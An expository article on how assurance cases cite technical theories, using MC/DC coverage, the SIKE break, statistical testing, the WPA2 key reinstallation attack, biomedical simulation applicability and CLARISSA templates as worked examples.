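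NASA's standard for models and simulations, first issued in 2008 after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, also considers the consequence of a decision and the model's influence on it. The original version rates a model from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors. Two of these, the history of the model's use and the qualifications of the people involved, closely match the previous applications and authors in Bloomfield and Rushby's list. Most of the others are technical, such as verification, validation and the quality of the input data. By comparison, Bloomfield and Rushby's list gives too little weight to the most useful ground for calling a theory credible, which is that somebody has tested it and published the results.

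Aviation also requires stronger evidence for more critical software. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, tests of software at the three most critical levels (A to C) must execute every statement. At levels A and B, tests must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Only level A requires MC/DC. The grading applies to the evidence about the software, not to the theory behind it, but it means that the theory of MC/DC is used where an error would do the most harm.

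### What MC/DC requires

In this context, a decision is a true-or-false expression in a program, such as "A and (B or C)". Its conditions are the parts that are themselves true or false, here A, B and C. A set of tests achieves MC/DC if:

- the tests use every point of entry to and exit from the program
- every decision comes out both true and false
- every condition takes both values
- the tests show that every condition independently affects the outcome of its decision.

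Four tests are enough for "A and (B or C)":

| Test | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | false | true | false | false |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 2 and 3 for C.

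The independence requirement makes MC/DC more demanding than weaker measures. For the decision "A or B", a tester could meet every other requirement by setting both conditions to true and then both to false. But a program that mistakenly evaluated only A would pass both tests.

Testing every combination would be more thorough still, but the number of tests soon becomes impractical. A decision with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report that software from five avionics units in 1995 included decisions with 36 or more conditions. Testing all combinations of 36 inputs would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC might take as few as 37 tests.

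### From coverage to "no unintended functions"

Coverage is only a measurement, and developers want to use it to conclude that the code contains no unintended functions. The reasoning, which Hayhurst and colleagues take largely from official clarifications of DO-178B, goes as follows:

1. Developers write tests from the requirements, and compare each result with what the requirement calls for.
2. They measure which parts of the code's structure these tests exercise.
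3. They explain every part that the tests missed. Perhaps a test is missing, or nobody wrote down a requirement, or the code serves no purpose.
4. They add tests, correct the requirements or remove code until they have dealt with every gap.
5. Every part of the code has now run in a test that came from a requirement, so the developers infer that no part does something nobody asked for.

The official text claims only that this gives "a greater level of confidence" that there are no unintended functions. Bloomfield and Rushby use MC/DC as an example of a theory that could justify the stronger, unqualified claim that the code contains none. The difference matters because a test can run a piece of code without revealing everything it does. One of the tutorial's examples is a requirement to set x to twice y. Suppose the programmer writes y × y by mistake. If the tester picks y = 2, the correct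 and actual results are both 4, so the test passes and the coverage tool reports nothing missing. Almost any other value would have exposed the error, but coverage does not depend on which value the tester picks.

The reasoning also fails if engineers under pressure to reach full coverage read the code and write tests to reach whatever remains. They may then exercise an unintended function without asking whether a requirement calls for it. Hayhurst and colleagues stress that such tests do not meet the objective in DO-178B. They also warn that covering the source code doesn't guarantee covering the machine code compiled from it. They cite an estimate that tests which execute every source statement might execute 75% or less of the machine-code statements.

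### How program structure changes what coverage detects

A more serious problem is that MC/DC treats the same logic differently depending on how a programmer writes it. A programmer can write "A and (B or C)" on one line, or first compute D as "B or C" and then compute "A and D". The two versions always give the same answer, but the second contains two simple decisions instead of one complicated one.

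The following four tests achieve MC/DC on the split version:

| Test | A | B | C | D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | true | true | true | true |

These tests show that B and C each affect D, but only while A is false, when D doesn't affect the outcome. If the programmer should have written "B and C" instead of "B or C", all four tests still pass. The four tests for the one-line version catch this fault, because the correct program would return false in the first two.

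Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, measured how much this matters in realistic software. They produced a split and a combined version of each of six industrial systems from civil aviation and two toy examples. They used a model checker, a tool that explores a program's possible behaviors, to generate tests that covered as much of the split version as any tests could, then ran the same tests on the combined version. For the six industrial systems, the tests achieved between 13.6% and 88.3% of the coverage possible there, averaging 70.5%. The probability of so large a difference by chance was 0.031, the lowest value their statistical test could give with six systems. Coverage hardly fell for the toy examples, so anyone who had tried the theory only on small examples would have missed the problem.

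Lower coverage matters only if the tests also find fewer faults. Heimdahl, Whalen and Rajan examined this in five industrial systems in *On MC/DC and implementation structure* (2008). Gay, Rajan and colleagues repeated both experiments more rigorously on four systems from Rockwell Collins in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (2016). They seeded each version of each system with 912 to 8,145 faults, such as a changed operator or a swapped variable, one at a time. They generated tests separately for each version and drew 100 reduced test sets that kept the full coverage. The table gives the medians, with the split version before the combined version in each pair.

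| System | Number of tests | Faults found, checking outputs only | Faults found, checking all variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager 1 | 27 / 450 | 1.5% / 67.8% | 72.3% / 68.0% |
| Display manager 2 | 69 / 250 | 85.0% / 88.8% | 94.5% / 89.0% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 68 / 334 | 51.2% / 85.6% | 92.3% / 85.7% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 28 / 63 | 61.0% / 74.9% | 92.3% / 78.1% |

Tests that achieved the maximum possible coverage of the first display manager's split version found fewer than one fault in 60 when testers checked only the program's outputs. Structure made little difference for the second display manager.

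The result reverses when testers check every internal variable as well. The split version has many more internal variables (576 against 28 in the first display manager), which gives testers more places to notice a fault. Gay and colleagues consider this too much work for most projects, since somebody has to specify the right value of every variable. So tests with the same coverage figure can differ greatly in how well they find faults, depending on how the programmers wrote the code and which variables the testers checked.

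The combined versions also needed more tests, and more tests usually find more faults. Gay and colleagues therefore cut the combined-version test sets to the size of the split-version sets and ran them on the split programs. For the first display manager, 27 combined-version tests found 25% of the faults, compared with 1.5% for the 27 tests designed for the split version. The number of tests explains only part of the difference.

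These experiments show that the MC/DC coverage figure guarantees much less than its reputation suggests. Developers also have a financial reason to split their decisions, because this makes full coverage cheaper. But the experiments don't show that MC/DC fails in certified aircraft software. The model checker generated its tests from the code, and Gay and colleagues note that it tends to produce the simplest inputs that achieve coverage. DO-178B asks for tests written from the requirements, which probably exercise the software more realistically. The four systems also came from one company, and the same circle of researchers ran all three studies.

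Controlled experiments revealed how strongly MC/DC depends on program structure, which its expert authors, official acceptance and many previous applications had not. Gay and colleagues recommend measuring coverage on a combined version of the program, even if the developers prefer to write and ship a split one. In *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Whalen, Gay and colleagues instead propose a stricter measure, in which the effect of each condition must reach something the tester observes. A case that cites either revision has a more credible theory than one that cites "MC/DC" by reputation.

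### The break of SIKE

Cryptography is a harder test of the grounds for credibility, because capable people try to prove its theories wrong and everyone can see when they succeed. SIKE was a method for two parties to agree on a secret key over a public network, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was based on SIDH, a scheme that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. On 5 July 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its public competition to choose such methods.

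*An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022), published on 30 July, showed how to recover the secret key with an ordinary computer. According to *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022), Castryck and Decru's program broke the smallest version submitted to NIST in less than an hour on a single processor core. The largest took about 20 hours. They later cut the time for the smallest to about ten minutes.

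Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a residual doubt that advances elsewhere might make a system's cryptographic keys too short. Developers who recorded that doubt about SIKE would have prepared for the wrong failure, because even its longest keys could be broken within a day.

The experts were partly right. SIKE relies on the difficulty of finding an isogeny, a particular kind of map, between two elliptic curves. In *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, a talk on the attack given days after its publication, Onuki (小貫, 2022) distinguishes two versions of this problem. In the general version, the attacker knows only the two curves. In the version behind SIKE, the attacker also knows where the map sends certain points, because the two parties have to publish this to agree on a key. Castryck and Decru's attack needs those points, so it does not solve the general problem. Years of failed attacks on the general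 problem were therefore good evidence that it is hard, which is necessary for SIKE to be secure but not sufficient. Asking Walton's question about what the experts asserted would have drawn attention to the difference.

Slides by Castryck and Decru (2023), also titled *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, list earlier attacks by other researchers on SIDH with unbalanced parameters and on SIDH with reused keys. These attacks were warnings, but none of them broke SIKE itself. In June 2022, a careful reviewer could have identified the published points as the most likely weakness, but could not have known that the whole scheme was about to fail.

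Before the attack, SIKE had a better record than most safety methods. It had received 11 years of scrutiny, counting from SIDH, and Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who broke a deliberately small version. Yet the attack depends on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997, before SIDH existed. Nobody had connected the two, and more years of scrutiny by the same specialists might not have helped. When an assurance case cites expert scrutiny of a theory, the range of the experts' fields deserves as much attention as the number of years.

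Public selection still has some value. NIST had not approved SIKE, and its fourth round was for candidates that it wanted to study further. Surviving three rounds supported the claim that SIKE was promising, which is weaker than the claim that it was secure. *The Castryck-Decru Attack on SIDH* (2022), a commentary written soon after the break, argues that it was better to find out then than after people had built real systems on the method. People also remember SIKE because it failed, and a fair estimate of how often such processes go wrong would have to count the candidates that have not been broken. But earlier in 2022, Ward Beullens had also broken Rainbow, a digital signature scheme that had reached the final group in the third round.

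Developers who wanted to use SIKE before it was broken could have limited how much depended on it. ASME's standard calls this reducing a model's influence. In a 2019 trial, Google and Cloudflare combined SIKE with X25519, an established key-exchange method, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. Breaking SIKE alone does not expose the trial's connections. An assurance case for the combined design would have had to claim only that at least one of the two methods was secure.

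## Claims that a theory applies to the system

Even a correct theory can't support a claim about a system it doesn't cover. A study of how safely young men drive in cities is little help to a father who wants to know whether Tim will drive his son safely across the mountains. A citation therefore needs an applicability claim as well as a credibility claim. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), who work at the assurance company DNV, call for a written justification of why the theory is acceptable in the circumstances.

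"The theory applies" is hard to check as a single claim. A reviewer would have to consider the design of the system, the definitions in the theory, the records of the test team and the habits of the users all at once. Authors can split it into six claims that people can check separately:

1. The system is of the kind the theory covers.
2. The terms mean the same in the theory and in the case.
3. The theory's assumptions hold in the intended use and environment.
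4. People carried out the method properly.
5. The evidence is what the theory requires.
6. The conclusion is no stronger than the theory allows.

### What supports each claim

Design documents and inspections usually show whether the system is the kind the theory covers. MC/DC, for example, is meant for programs that work by making true-or-false decisions. A neural network produces its answers mostly by arithmetic, so testers could fully cover the few decisions in its code and learn almost nothing about how it behaves.

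Differences in what a word means are harder to notice. Suppose the researchers counted every dented bumper as an accident, while the father checked only police records. Tim could have had no accidents by the father's definition and several by the researchers'. Bloomfield and Rushby report that many assurance arguments use words inconsistently even within a single argument. *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial remedy. For each claim, the people writing the case record the object it is about, the property it gives that object and the environment in which it holds, and these must match between the theory and the case. But two people can both write "accident" and mean different things, so somebody who knows both the theory and the system should also compare the definitions.

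Data from real operation is usually the best evidence for assumptions about use and environment. Developers can also build limits into the system so that it does not operate outside the conditions the theory assumes. These assumptions can become false after evaluators approve the case, for example if customers start using a machine outdoors, so somebody has to keep checking them.

Records of who did the work and how they did it support the claim that people carried out the method properly. Matching results from an independent team that repeats a sample of the work are stronger evidence, because even competent teams make mistakes.

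A team can follow its procedure and still produce the wrong evidence, for example by measuring MC/DC with tests written from the code instead of the requirements. Varadarajan and colleagues require authors to supply the evidence named in a theory each time they use the theory. A reviewer can check this by comparing the theory's list of evidence with what the project delivered.

A reviewer checks the strength of the conclusion by comparing the sentence in the case with the one in the theory. McGeorge and Glomsrud want the case's claim to be the one justified according to the theory. Bloomfield and Rushby require something similar at every step. If the argument needs a claim C, the support beneath it must establish exactly C, not a similar claim C′. Their software tool makes it hard to connect the wrong claims, but a person has to judge whether the justification given for C really supports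 only C′, because the tool can't check this.

Writing out all six claims for every theory would undo some of the benefit of citing theories. A case with 20 theories would gain 120 claims, many of them trivial. Authors can reasonably group claims that nobody would dispute, and a theory can come with its conditions already listed as preconditions. But an author who skips a claim because it seems obvious should at least be able to say what evidence would support it.

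### Failure-free statistical testing

Statistical testing is a good example because the mathematics is short and shows how much each broken condition weakens the claim. Suppose engineers want to claim that a shutdown system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as a reactor overheating. They run n test demands, and the system passes all of them.

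If the failure probability per demand were p, the system would pass any one test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, it would pass all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want this to be at most 1% if p is 0.001:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

A claim that a system's failure probability is at most 0.001 needs 4,603 passes. A system with a higher failure probability would be less likely to pass them all than one at exactly 0.001. For a small failure probability p, the number of passes needed is roughly 4.6 divided by p, so a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands needs about 46,000.

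The engineers can now claim "p is below 0.001 at 99% confidence". This means that a system that failed more often would have had less than a 1% chance of passing the tests. It does not mean that there is a 99% probability that p is below 0.001, so this theory alone doesn't support an author who writes "we are 99% sure". That claim also requires a view about p from before the tests. If the engineers had thought every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, almost the same number of passes would give them a 99% probability. But that starting view implies an even chance that the system fails on more than half of its demands, and nobody would install a shutdown system they thought so poor.

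The theory covers only systems with a stable failure probability per demand. It doesn't fit a system that wears out or learns between demands, and a system that runs continuously may not have separate demands. "Failure" must also mean the same thing in the theory and the case. If the testers accept a shutdown that comes two seconds late but the plant can't tolerate the delay, the 4,603 passes are evidence about the wrong property.

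The calculation also depends on four conditions, each of which needs its own evidence:

- The test demands are independent. Test logs can show that engineers reset the system each time and chose each demand without regard to earlier ones.
- The test demands are representative of real ones. Operating records can show what kinds of demand occur and how often.
- The check of each result is reliable. Engineers can plant known faults and see whether the test oracle notices them.
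- The software is unchanged. Engineers can compare checksums of the tested and the installed versions.

The table shows how the supportable bound on p changes when one of these conditions fails.

| Situation | Bound supported by 4,603 passes at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 0.001 |
| The oracle notices only half of all failures | 0.002 |
| Engineers ran 460 different demands about ten times each | 0.01 |
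| 1% of real demands are of a kind that engineers never tested | 0.011 |
| Programmers changed the software after the tests | None without further argument |

If the oracle detects half of the failures, the tests bound only p/2, so the bound on p doubles. This assumes that the oracle is equally likely to detect any failure. If it always misses one type, no number of tests will bound how often that type occurs. If the software always responds in the same way to the same input, the repeated demands add nothing, and the engineers effectively have only 460 tests.

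The unrepresentative tests do the most damage of the failures that still leave a bound. Let q be the failure probability on the untested kind of demand. The overall failure probability is

0.99p + 0.01q.

The tests support p < 0.001, but they give no information about q, which could be as high as 1. The most that the engineers can claim is therefore

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011,

which is eleven times the original figure. More tests of the familiar kind can't solve the problem. Even if the system never failed on familiar demands, the bound would be 0.01.

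A few tests of the missing kind help much more. Suppose the engineers extend the original campaign to 9,209 passes, which supports p < 0.0005, and add 90 passes on the untested kind, which supports q < 0.05. The overall bound is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.05, or just under 0.001. The confidence is now at least 98% instead of 99%, because either of the two results could be a fluke. Choosing representative demands at the beginning would have required fewer tests. A random sample of 4,603 real demands would have included about 46 of the missing kind, and the original calculation would have been valid. The engineers also need evidence that the missing kind makes up 1% of demands, since at 3% the original bound would be about 0.031.

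Selective reporting can invalidate the calculation even if every individual test is sound. A system with a failure probability of 0.001 per test has a 1% chance of passing 4,603 tests in a row. If a team runs ten such campaigns, the chance that at least one has no failures is nearly 10%, and the team could report only that one. That report would show no sign of the other campaigns, so a reviewer needs a record of all of them.

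### Two proofs about Wi-Fi and the gap between them

For the shutdown system, the conditions are known and the engineers only have to check them. For WPA2, a security protocol that protects much of the world's Wi-Fi, nobody had established an important condition that neither of two theories covered. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) reported a serious weakness in the protocol, even though researchers had proved its main parts secure.

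When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a secret key. This exchange is called the four-way handshake. The laptop then installs the key, meaning it starts encrypting data with it. For each packet, it also uses a nonce (a "number used once"), which must never repeat with the same key. WPA2 takes the nonce from a counter that restarts whenever a device installs a key.

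Vanhoef's conference slides of the same title (2017) give three reasons why the handshake had seemed secure. Nobody had found an attack in over a decade, apart from password guessing. Researchers had proved that the key the handshake produces is secret, and others had proved the encryption secure. By the standards of the previous section, these theories had good credentials.

The weakness was that a device could install the same key more than once. Each reinstallation reset the nonce counter, so nonces repeated and an attacker could decrypt data. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that this didn't contradict the proofs about the handshake. The key remained secret, and an attacker still couldn't impersonate either side during the handshake. The proofs about the encryption also held, because they assumed that nonces never repeat.

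Changhua He and four colleagues had published the main proof about the handshake in 2005. According to Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, it contained three simplifications, any one of which was enough to hide the problem:

- He and colleagues didn't model the properties of the encryption that would use the key.
- They modeled only one of the protocol's counters, the one for the key that all devices on a network share, and took it that this counter always increases. Devices that follow the standard can break that rule.
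- They modeled the handshake as a fixed sequence of messages, without the repeats and other transitions that allow a counter to reset.

None of this was a mistake in the proof, since a model has to leave something out. The mistake would be to cite it for a claim about the whole protocol. Write H for "the key is secret" and N for "no nonce repeats with the same key". Someone who wants to claim that the data is confidential needs

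(H ∧ N) → the data is confidential.

The handshake proof supported H, and the encryption proofs supported the implication. None of these proofs supported N, an applicability claim for the encryption theory. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green concludes that people had examined the two parts closely, but apparently nobody had examined them connected.

Writing N as a separate claim would have raised the right question, but an author could still have answered it wrongly by saying that the counter goes up by one with every packet. That answer sounds convincing but is true only between installations. To find the error, a reviewer would have had to ask what else can change the counter.

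Green thinks nobody analyzed the combination because the analysis is hard, since the number of cases grows exponentially with the size of a protocol. A reader commented on his post that joining the proofs would have been easy if the standards body had required it. Later work suggests Green was closer to the truth, because Cremers and colleagues found that ruling out repeated nonces was clearly the most complicated part of proving that the key stays secret.

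Even a proof about the complete standard would not automatically apply to a particular phone. Green complains that the standard does not formally describe the states a device goes through in the handshake, so programmers had to work from scattered pieces of pseudocode. Their products behaved differently. He says that iOS and Windows rejected the repeated installation, while Android 6 set the key to all zeros. The description "a device that uses WPA2" was therefore too broad to support the claim that the system is of the kind the theory covers.

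### How researchers repaired the WPA2 argument

Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017 and argued informally that they would work. The standards body adopted a slightly different countermeasure. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that defeated both the proposed countermeasures and the adopted one. The informal arguments had addressed the known attacks but had not shown that nonces could no longer repeat in some other way.

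Cremers and colleagues then built a much fuller model, which includes key installation, repeated messages, the network's shared key and the power-saving sleep mode. It deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that an attacker who sees a repeated nonce learns the key. Without the countermeasures, the model reproduced the 2017 attacks. This is important evidence that the model applies to the real protocol, because it shows that the model contains the features that made the protocol fail.

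They then added two rules that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested. A device must not reset or change the nonce of an installed key, and it must delete the network's shared key before entering sleep mode. With help from an automated prover, they proved that under these rules the keys stay secret and both sides of the handshake correctly identify each other.

The new proof holds only if the secret that a device and the access point share beforehand, such as the Wi-Fi password, remains secret. Cremers and colleagues also exclude side channels (information that leaks through timing or power use, for example), the wider design of Wi-Fi and errors in individual products. One such error, called Kr00k, made some Wi-Fi chips continue to encrypt and send data after a device had disconnected. It didn't contradict the new proof, which is about the design. A router manufacturer who cites the proof still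 has to show that the router's software and chip follow the patched design.

### Evidence from other conditions

In medicine, people often know from the start that their evidence doesn't match the intended use. *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models* (Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues, 2017) addresses simulations that predict what will happen inside a patient. Testing such a prediction directly may be unethical, technically impossible or too expensive, so developers compare the simulation with a laboratory experiment instead. They then need to argue that agreement with the experiment is a reason to trust the simulation for patients.

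Pathmanathan and colleagues define applicability as the relevance of the model and its validation evidence to the proposed use. They found no well-established way to assess it, so they break the question into smaller ones. Consider a simulation of how much an implant heats the surrounding tissue during an MRI scan. Its developers tested the simulation by putting the implant into a container of salt water, applying a radiofrequency field and measuring the temperature. The analysis then goes roughly as follows:

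1. The developers describe the intended use, including both the real situation and the version of the model that will represent it.
2. They describe the experiment and the version of the model that they compared with it.
3. They list what the two versions of the model share. Here, both use the same equations for electromagnetic fields and heat, and the same electrical properties for the implant.
4. They list what differs between the two versions, such as a simulated human body in place of a container.
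5. They list what differs in reality. Patients vary in age, sex and build, the implant's wire may follow another path through the body, and a complete scanner replaces the single coil.
6. For each shared part, they ask whether it is still appropriate given each real difference. For each changed part, they ask why anyone should trust the change.

The answers can differ between parts of the model. The equations for electromagnetic fields hold in both salt water and people. The heat equation is more doubtful, because blood carries heat away and still water has no circulation. A model that leaves out this cooling will usually overestimate temperatures, which is an error on the safe side. Assuming the wrong path for the wire might not be a safe error, because a different path could make the implant heat up more. The developers would have to simulate many paths, and ideally test some of them.

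*In silico trials*, a review of predictive models in the regulation of biomedical products, distinguishes two gaps that developers could easily confuse. One is in the inputs, such as blood pressure or device size, where the experiments may not cover the range found in use. The other is in the outputs, where the quantity that matters may be impossible to measure, so researchers have to measure a related one. *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model* describes a simulation of new tuberculosis treatments that has only the first gap. Its validation compared concentrations of IFN-γ, an accepted marker of immune response and the quantity the simulation is meant to predict. But the comparison used one therapeutic vaccine and one clinical trial, so the conditions overlapped only partly with the intended use. The plan therefore sets a "medium" goal for applicability. An overall verdict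 of "applicable" would not have shown that the outputs matched the intended use while the inputs matched it only partly.

Pathmanathan and colleagues think their method is relevant well beyond medicine, and it does suit other theories. For WPA2, a list of the differences between the 2005 model and a real device would have included key installation and repeated messages. But the method depends on somebody noticing each difference, so it needs a separate claim that the list is complete. The method also gives no rule for how many differences are too many. People answer its questions with evidence where they have it and otherwise with expert judgment, and another expert can see which judgment to dispute.

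### When a mismatch defeats the citation

A mismatch between theory and system is an undercutting defeater. It weakens the argument, but the conclusion may still be true. From 2005 to 2017, the missing claim about nonces was a reason to doubt that proofs had established the security of WPA2, whether or not anyone could break it. The key reinstallation attack, published in 2017, then provided evidence that WPA2 was not secure.

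Whether authors can still cite a theory when one of its conditions fails depends mainly on whether they can say how the failure changes the conclusion. For the shutdown system, the untested demands raise the bound from 0.001 to 0.011, so if the plant needs only 0.02, the authors can claim the weaker bound. Authors can likewise still use the simulation of the implant despite the missing blood flow, provided somebody shows that the error is on the safe side.

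Some conditions don't allow a discount of this kind. A single repeated nonce can expose the messages that used it, so showing that nonces almost never repeat does not show that the encryption is almost secure. In such cases, the citation fails until authors either make the condition true, as the patches to WPA2 do, or find a theory that doesn't need it.

Small mismatches are also more serious when there is an attacker. The bound of 0.011 depends on the assumption that the untested kind of demand occurs 1% of the time. That may be reasonable if demands come from overheating and equipment faults. If an attacker can choose the demands, they may all be of the untested kind, and the 4,603 passes then support no useful bound. Authors should therefore be cautious about reusing a statistical safety argument for security, even when the system and the tests are the same.

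Varadarajan and colleagues require a theory to list as defeaters any weaknesses its developers know about. Each time authors use the theory, they must either refute each defeater with evidence or justify accepting the remaining risk. The rule is sensible, but it covers only mismatches that somebody has foreseen. The 2005 proof would probably not have listed key installation, because the people who wrote the proof had no reason to think key installation mattered.

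An argument that bridges a mismatch can also become so long that the original theory contributes little. If developers have to test a simulation again for every type of patient, those tests support the claim and the salt-water experiment is only background. A short bridging argument about one system belongs in that system's assurance case. If many systems have the same mismatch, specialists should extend the theory, as Cremers and colleagues did for WPA2, so that each manufacturer doesn't have to write its own bridging argument.

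## Theories as reusable, pre-approved templates

Specialists who develop a theory can also write the piece of argument that its users will need. Bloomfield and Rushby call this piece a template. It is a generic subcase with claims, steps, side-claims, places for evidence, and placeholders for the details of a particular system. They call a theory "pre-certified" if its own assessment has become generally accepted. Authors who cite such a theory have to show that they are using it properly, but they don't have to defend it again.

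A theory can exist without a template. If a theory supports subcases with several different structures, authors write their own steps and cite the theory in the justifications. A template fixes one structure, so software can fill it in or check that someone else has filled it in correctly.

### Filling in a template

Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of ArduCopter, an autonomous quadcopter that runs on open-source autopilot software. A research team was developing a failsafe monitor for it called AFS. Honeywell has a requirements notation called CLEAR and tools that support it. A theory could explain how to use these tools to establish that requirements written in CLEAR are correct.

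This theory's template has the top claim "requirements for x are correct", where x is a placeholder. To support the claim "requirements for ArduCopter AFS are correct", x is replaced with "ArduCopter AFS" throughout the template.

The template also has a precondition, "requirements for x are written in CLEAR". A precondition is a side-claim that authors must support before they apply the template. It is logically no different from the other side-claims, but authors can support those later. If the AFS requirements were in ordinary English, the template would be useless, and the authors would want to know this before they spent weeks collecting evidence.

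A template amounts to a general statement. Write Pre(x) for the precondition, S₁(x) to Sₙ(x) for the other claims that users must support, and C(x) for the top claim. The specialists have to justify the statement that, for every x,

(Pre(x) ∧ S₁(x) ∧ … ∧ Sₙ(x)) → C(x).

Replacing x with AFS gives a rule that needs no further justification, because it is a special case of one that the specialists have already justified. Only the claims on the left need support.

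This gives the specialists a harder job than an author who argues about one drone, because their statement must hold for systems they have never seen. Suppose the CLEAR tools worked well on 50 requirements but missed conflicts among 5,000, and no condition in the template mentioned size. Someone using the template for a large system could then support every claim in it and still reach a false conclusion. Specialists who test a template only on small examples may not notice the missing condition, just as toy programs barely revealed how much MC/DC depends on program structure.

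If the theory covers only consistency and completeness, the top claim should also make clear that "correct" means only that. A tool might detect that two requirements contradict each other, but it can't detect that a drone needs more battery power to get home than the requirements allow for.

### Copying a template or citing it

Authors can use a filled-in template in two ways, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to macros and subroutines in programming. A macro is text that software copies into a program wherever the macro's name appears. Authors who use a template this way copy all its nodes into their argument. A subroutine stays in one place, and the program calls it when needed. When authors use a template this way, their argument refers to the theory for the steps in between.

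In Bloomfield and Rushby's view, other methods use templates as macros, meaning that the template is only a diagram, which authors fill in and then must justify along with the rest of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby's own templates include the written justifications and the theory behind them. The table compares what somebody has to check under each approach.

| What somebody has to check | Template copied as a diagram | Pre-certified theory cited |
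|---|---|---|
| The steps inside the template | Yes, in every copy | No |
| Where the theory came from and who accepted it | Only if the steps rely on it | Yes |
| Preconditions and side-claims for this system | Yes | Yes |
| Relevance and weight of this system's evidence | Yes | Yes |
| How the subcase connects to the rest of the argument | Yes | Yes |

Citing the theory saves only the work in the first row. This is a lot of work if the template has 30 internal steps and five conditions, but almost none if it has one step. The published template for MC/DC has little more than one step. An author who cites it is mainly citing the explanation of the method, which would be just as useful without the diagram.

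Authors can also edit a copy. Someone may quietly delete a side-claim that is awkward to support, and the acceptance of the original theory then no longer covers the copy. But a reader can follow a copied argument without opening another document. A tool could display the filled-in steps and mark them as unchanged from an accepted theory, so that readers can follow the argument in one place and see that the acceptance still applies.

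### How CLARISSA applies a theory

CLARISSA is a set of prototype tools for Assurance 2.0, built by Honeywell, Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. In *CLARISSA*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues describe an assurance case for ArduCopter that uses four theories, including a theory of static analysis. The top claim of that theory is that a given tool guarantees, by static analysis of given source or binary code, that the code has a given property in a given environment.

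The authors of a case go through five steps:

1. They choose a theory whose top claim fits the claim they need to support. For ArduCopter, they needed a claim about the results of a tool called the Checker Framework, so they chose the theory of static analysis and put that tool's name in place of the general one.
2. They meet the preconditions. In the MC/DC theory, for example, there must be a complete set of tests based on the requirements, and these tests must cover all the requirements.
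3. They supply the evidence that the theory lists. For MC/DC this includes the tests themselves, an analysis of how well they cover the requirements, and the measurements of code coverage.
4. They match the object, property and environment in each claim to the types in the theory. A claim about a pilot can't fill a place meant for a software component.
5. They refute or accept each defeater listed in the theory.

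Only the preconditions have to be met before the template is in place. Varadarajan and colleagues treat the last three steps as "post-conditions", which authors complete afterward.

Software can do much of the matching. In the ArduCopter paper, Varadarajan and colleagues define T as the tool and X as the form of the code, then swap the two letters when they fill in the template. Readers can easily tell what they meant, but a program that checked types would reject "binary" as the name of a tool.

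In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) explain how CLARISSA does such checks. It translates the case into logical rules, which a reasoning program uses to answer questions such as whether authors have applied a theory in line with its definition. The program also shows how it reached its answers, so authors can find what went wrong.

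Murugesan and colleagues use Tim to illustrate the gaps they want to catch. In one example, a testimonial praises his driving but mentions a minor accident that is missing from the official records, which contradicts the claim that he has had no accidents. In another, his licence comes from a different state from the one where the game takes place. A program can find these problems only if somebody has entered the accident and the state into it. If the father summarises the testimonial as "good driver", the program can't detect the contradiction.

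The listed defeaters raise a similar problem, because nobody knows how many are missing. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, tried asking ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters for a nuclear safety project. He then borrowed a formula that biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If one search finds n₁ defeaters, another finds n₂, and m are in both lists, the estimated total is

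N = n₁n₂ / m.

Bloomfield's full lists, of about 40 defeaters, gave an estimate of roughly 70. He regards the number as speculation, partly because the two models probably learned from similar material. Their lists would then overlap more than independent lists would, which would make the estimate too low. Neither model found the defeater he considered most important, though they did find the general class it belongs to.

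### What automatic synthesis has produced

CLARISSA also has a synthesis assistant, which searches a library of theories and builds parts of an assurance case from their templates. It takes a top claim in a formal language, a description of the system, the theories, possible defeaters and the available evidence, and produces a diagram and a written summary. It can also generate many candidate cases for people to choose from, based on cost or how hard each case is to understand.

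Bloomfield tried this approach on HARDENS, a demonstration of a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission presents it as a showcase for high-assurance engineering with publicly available tools. Bloomfield reports in *Assuring Transformative Technologies* (2024) that ten generic theories, with some specific additions, could explain the core of the assurance case. This suggests that a complicated case can have a short outline.

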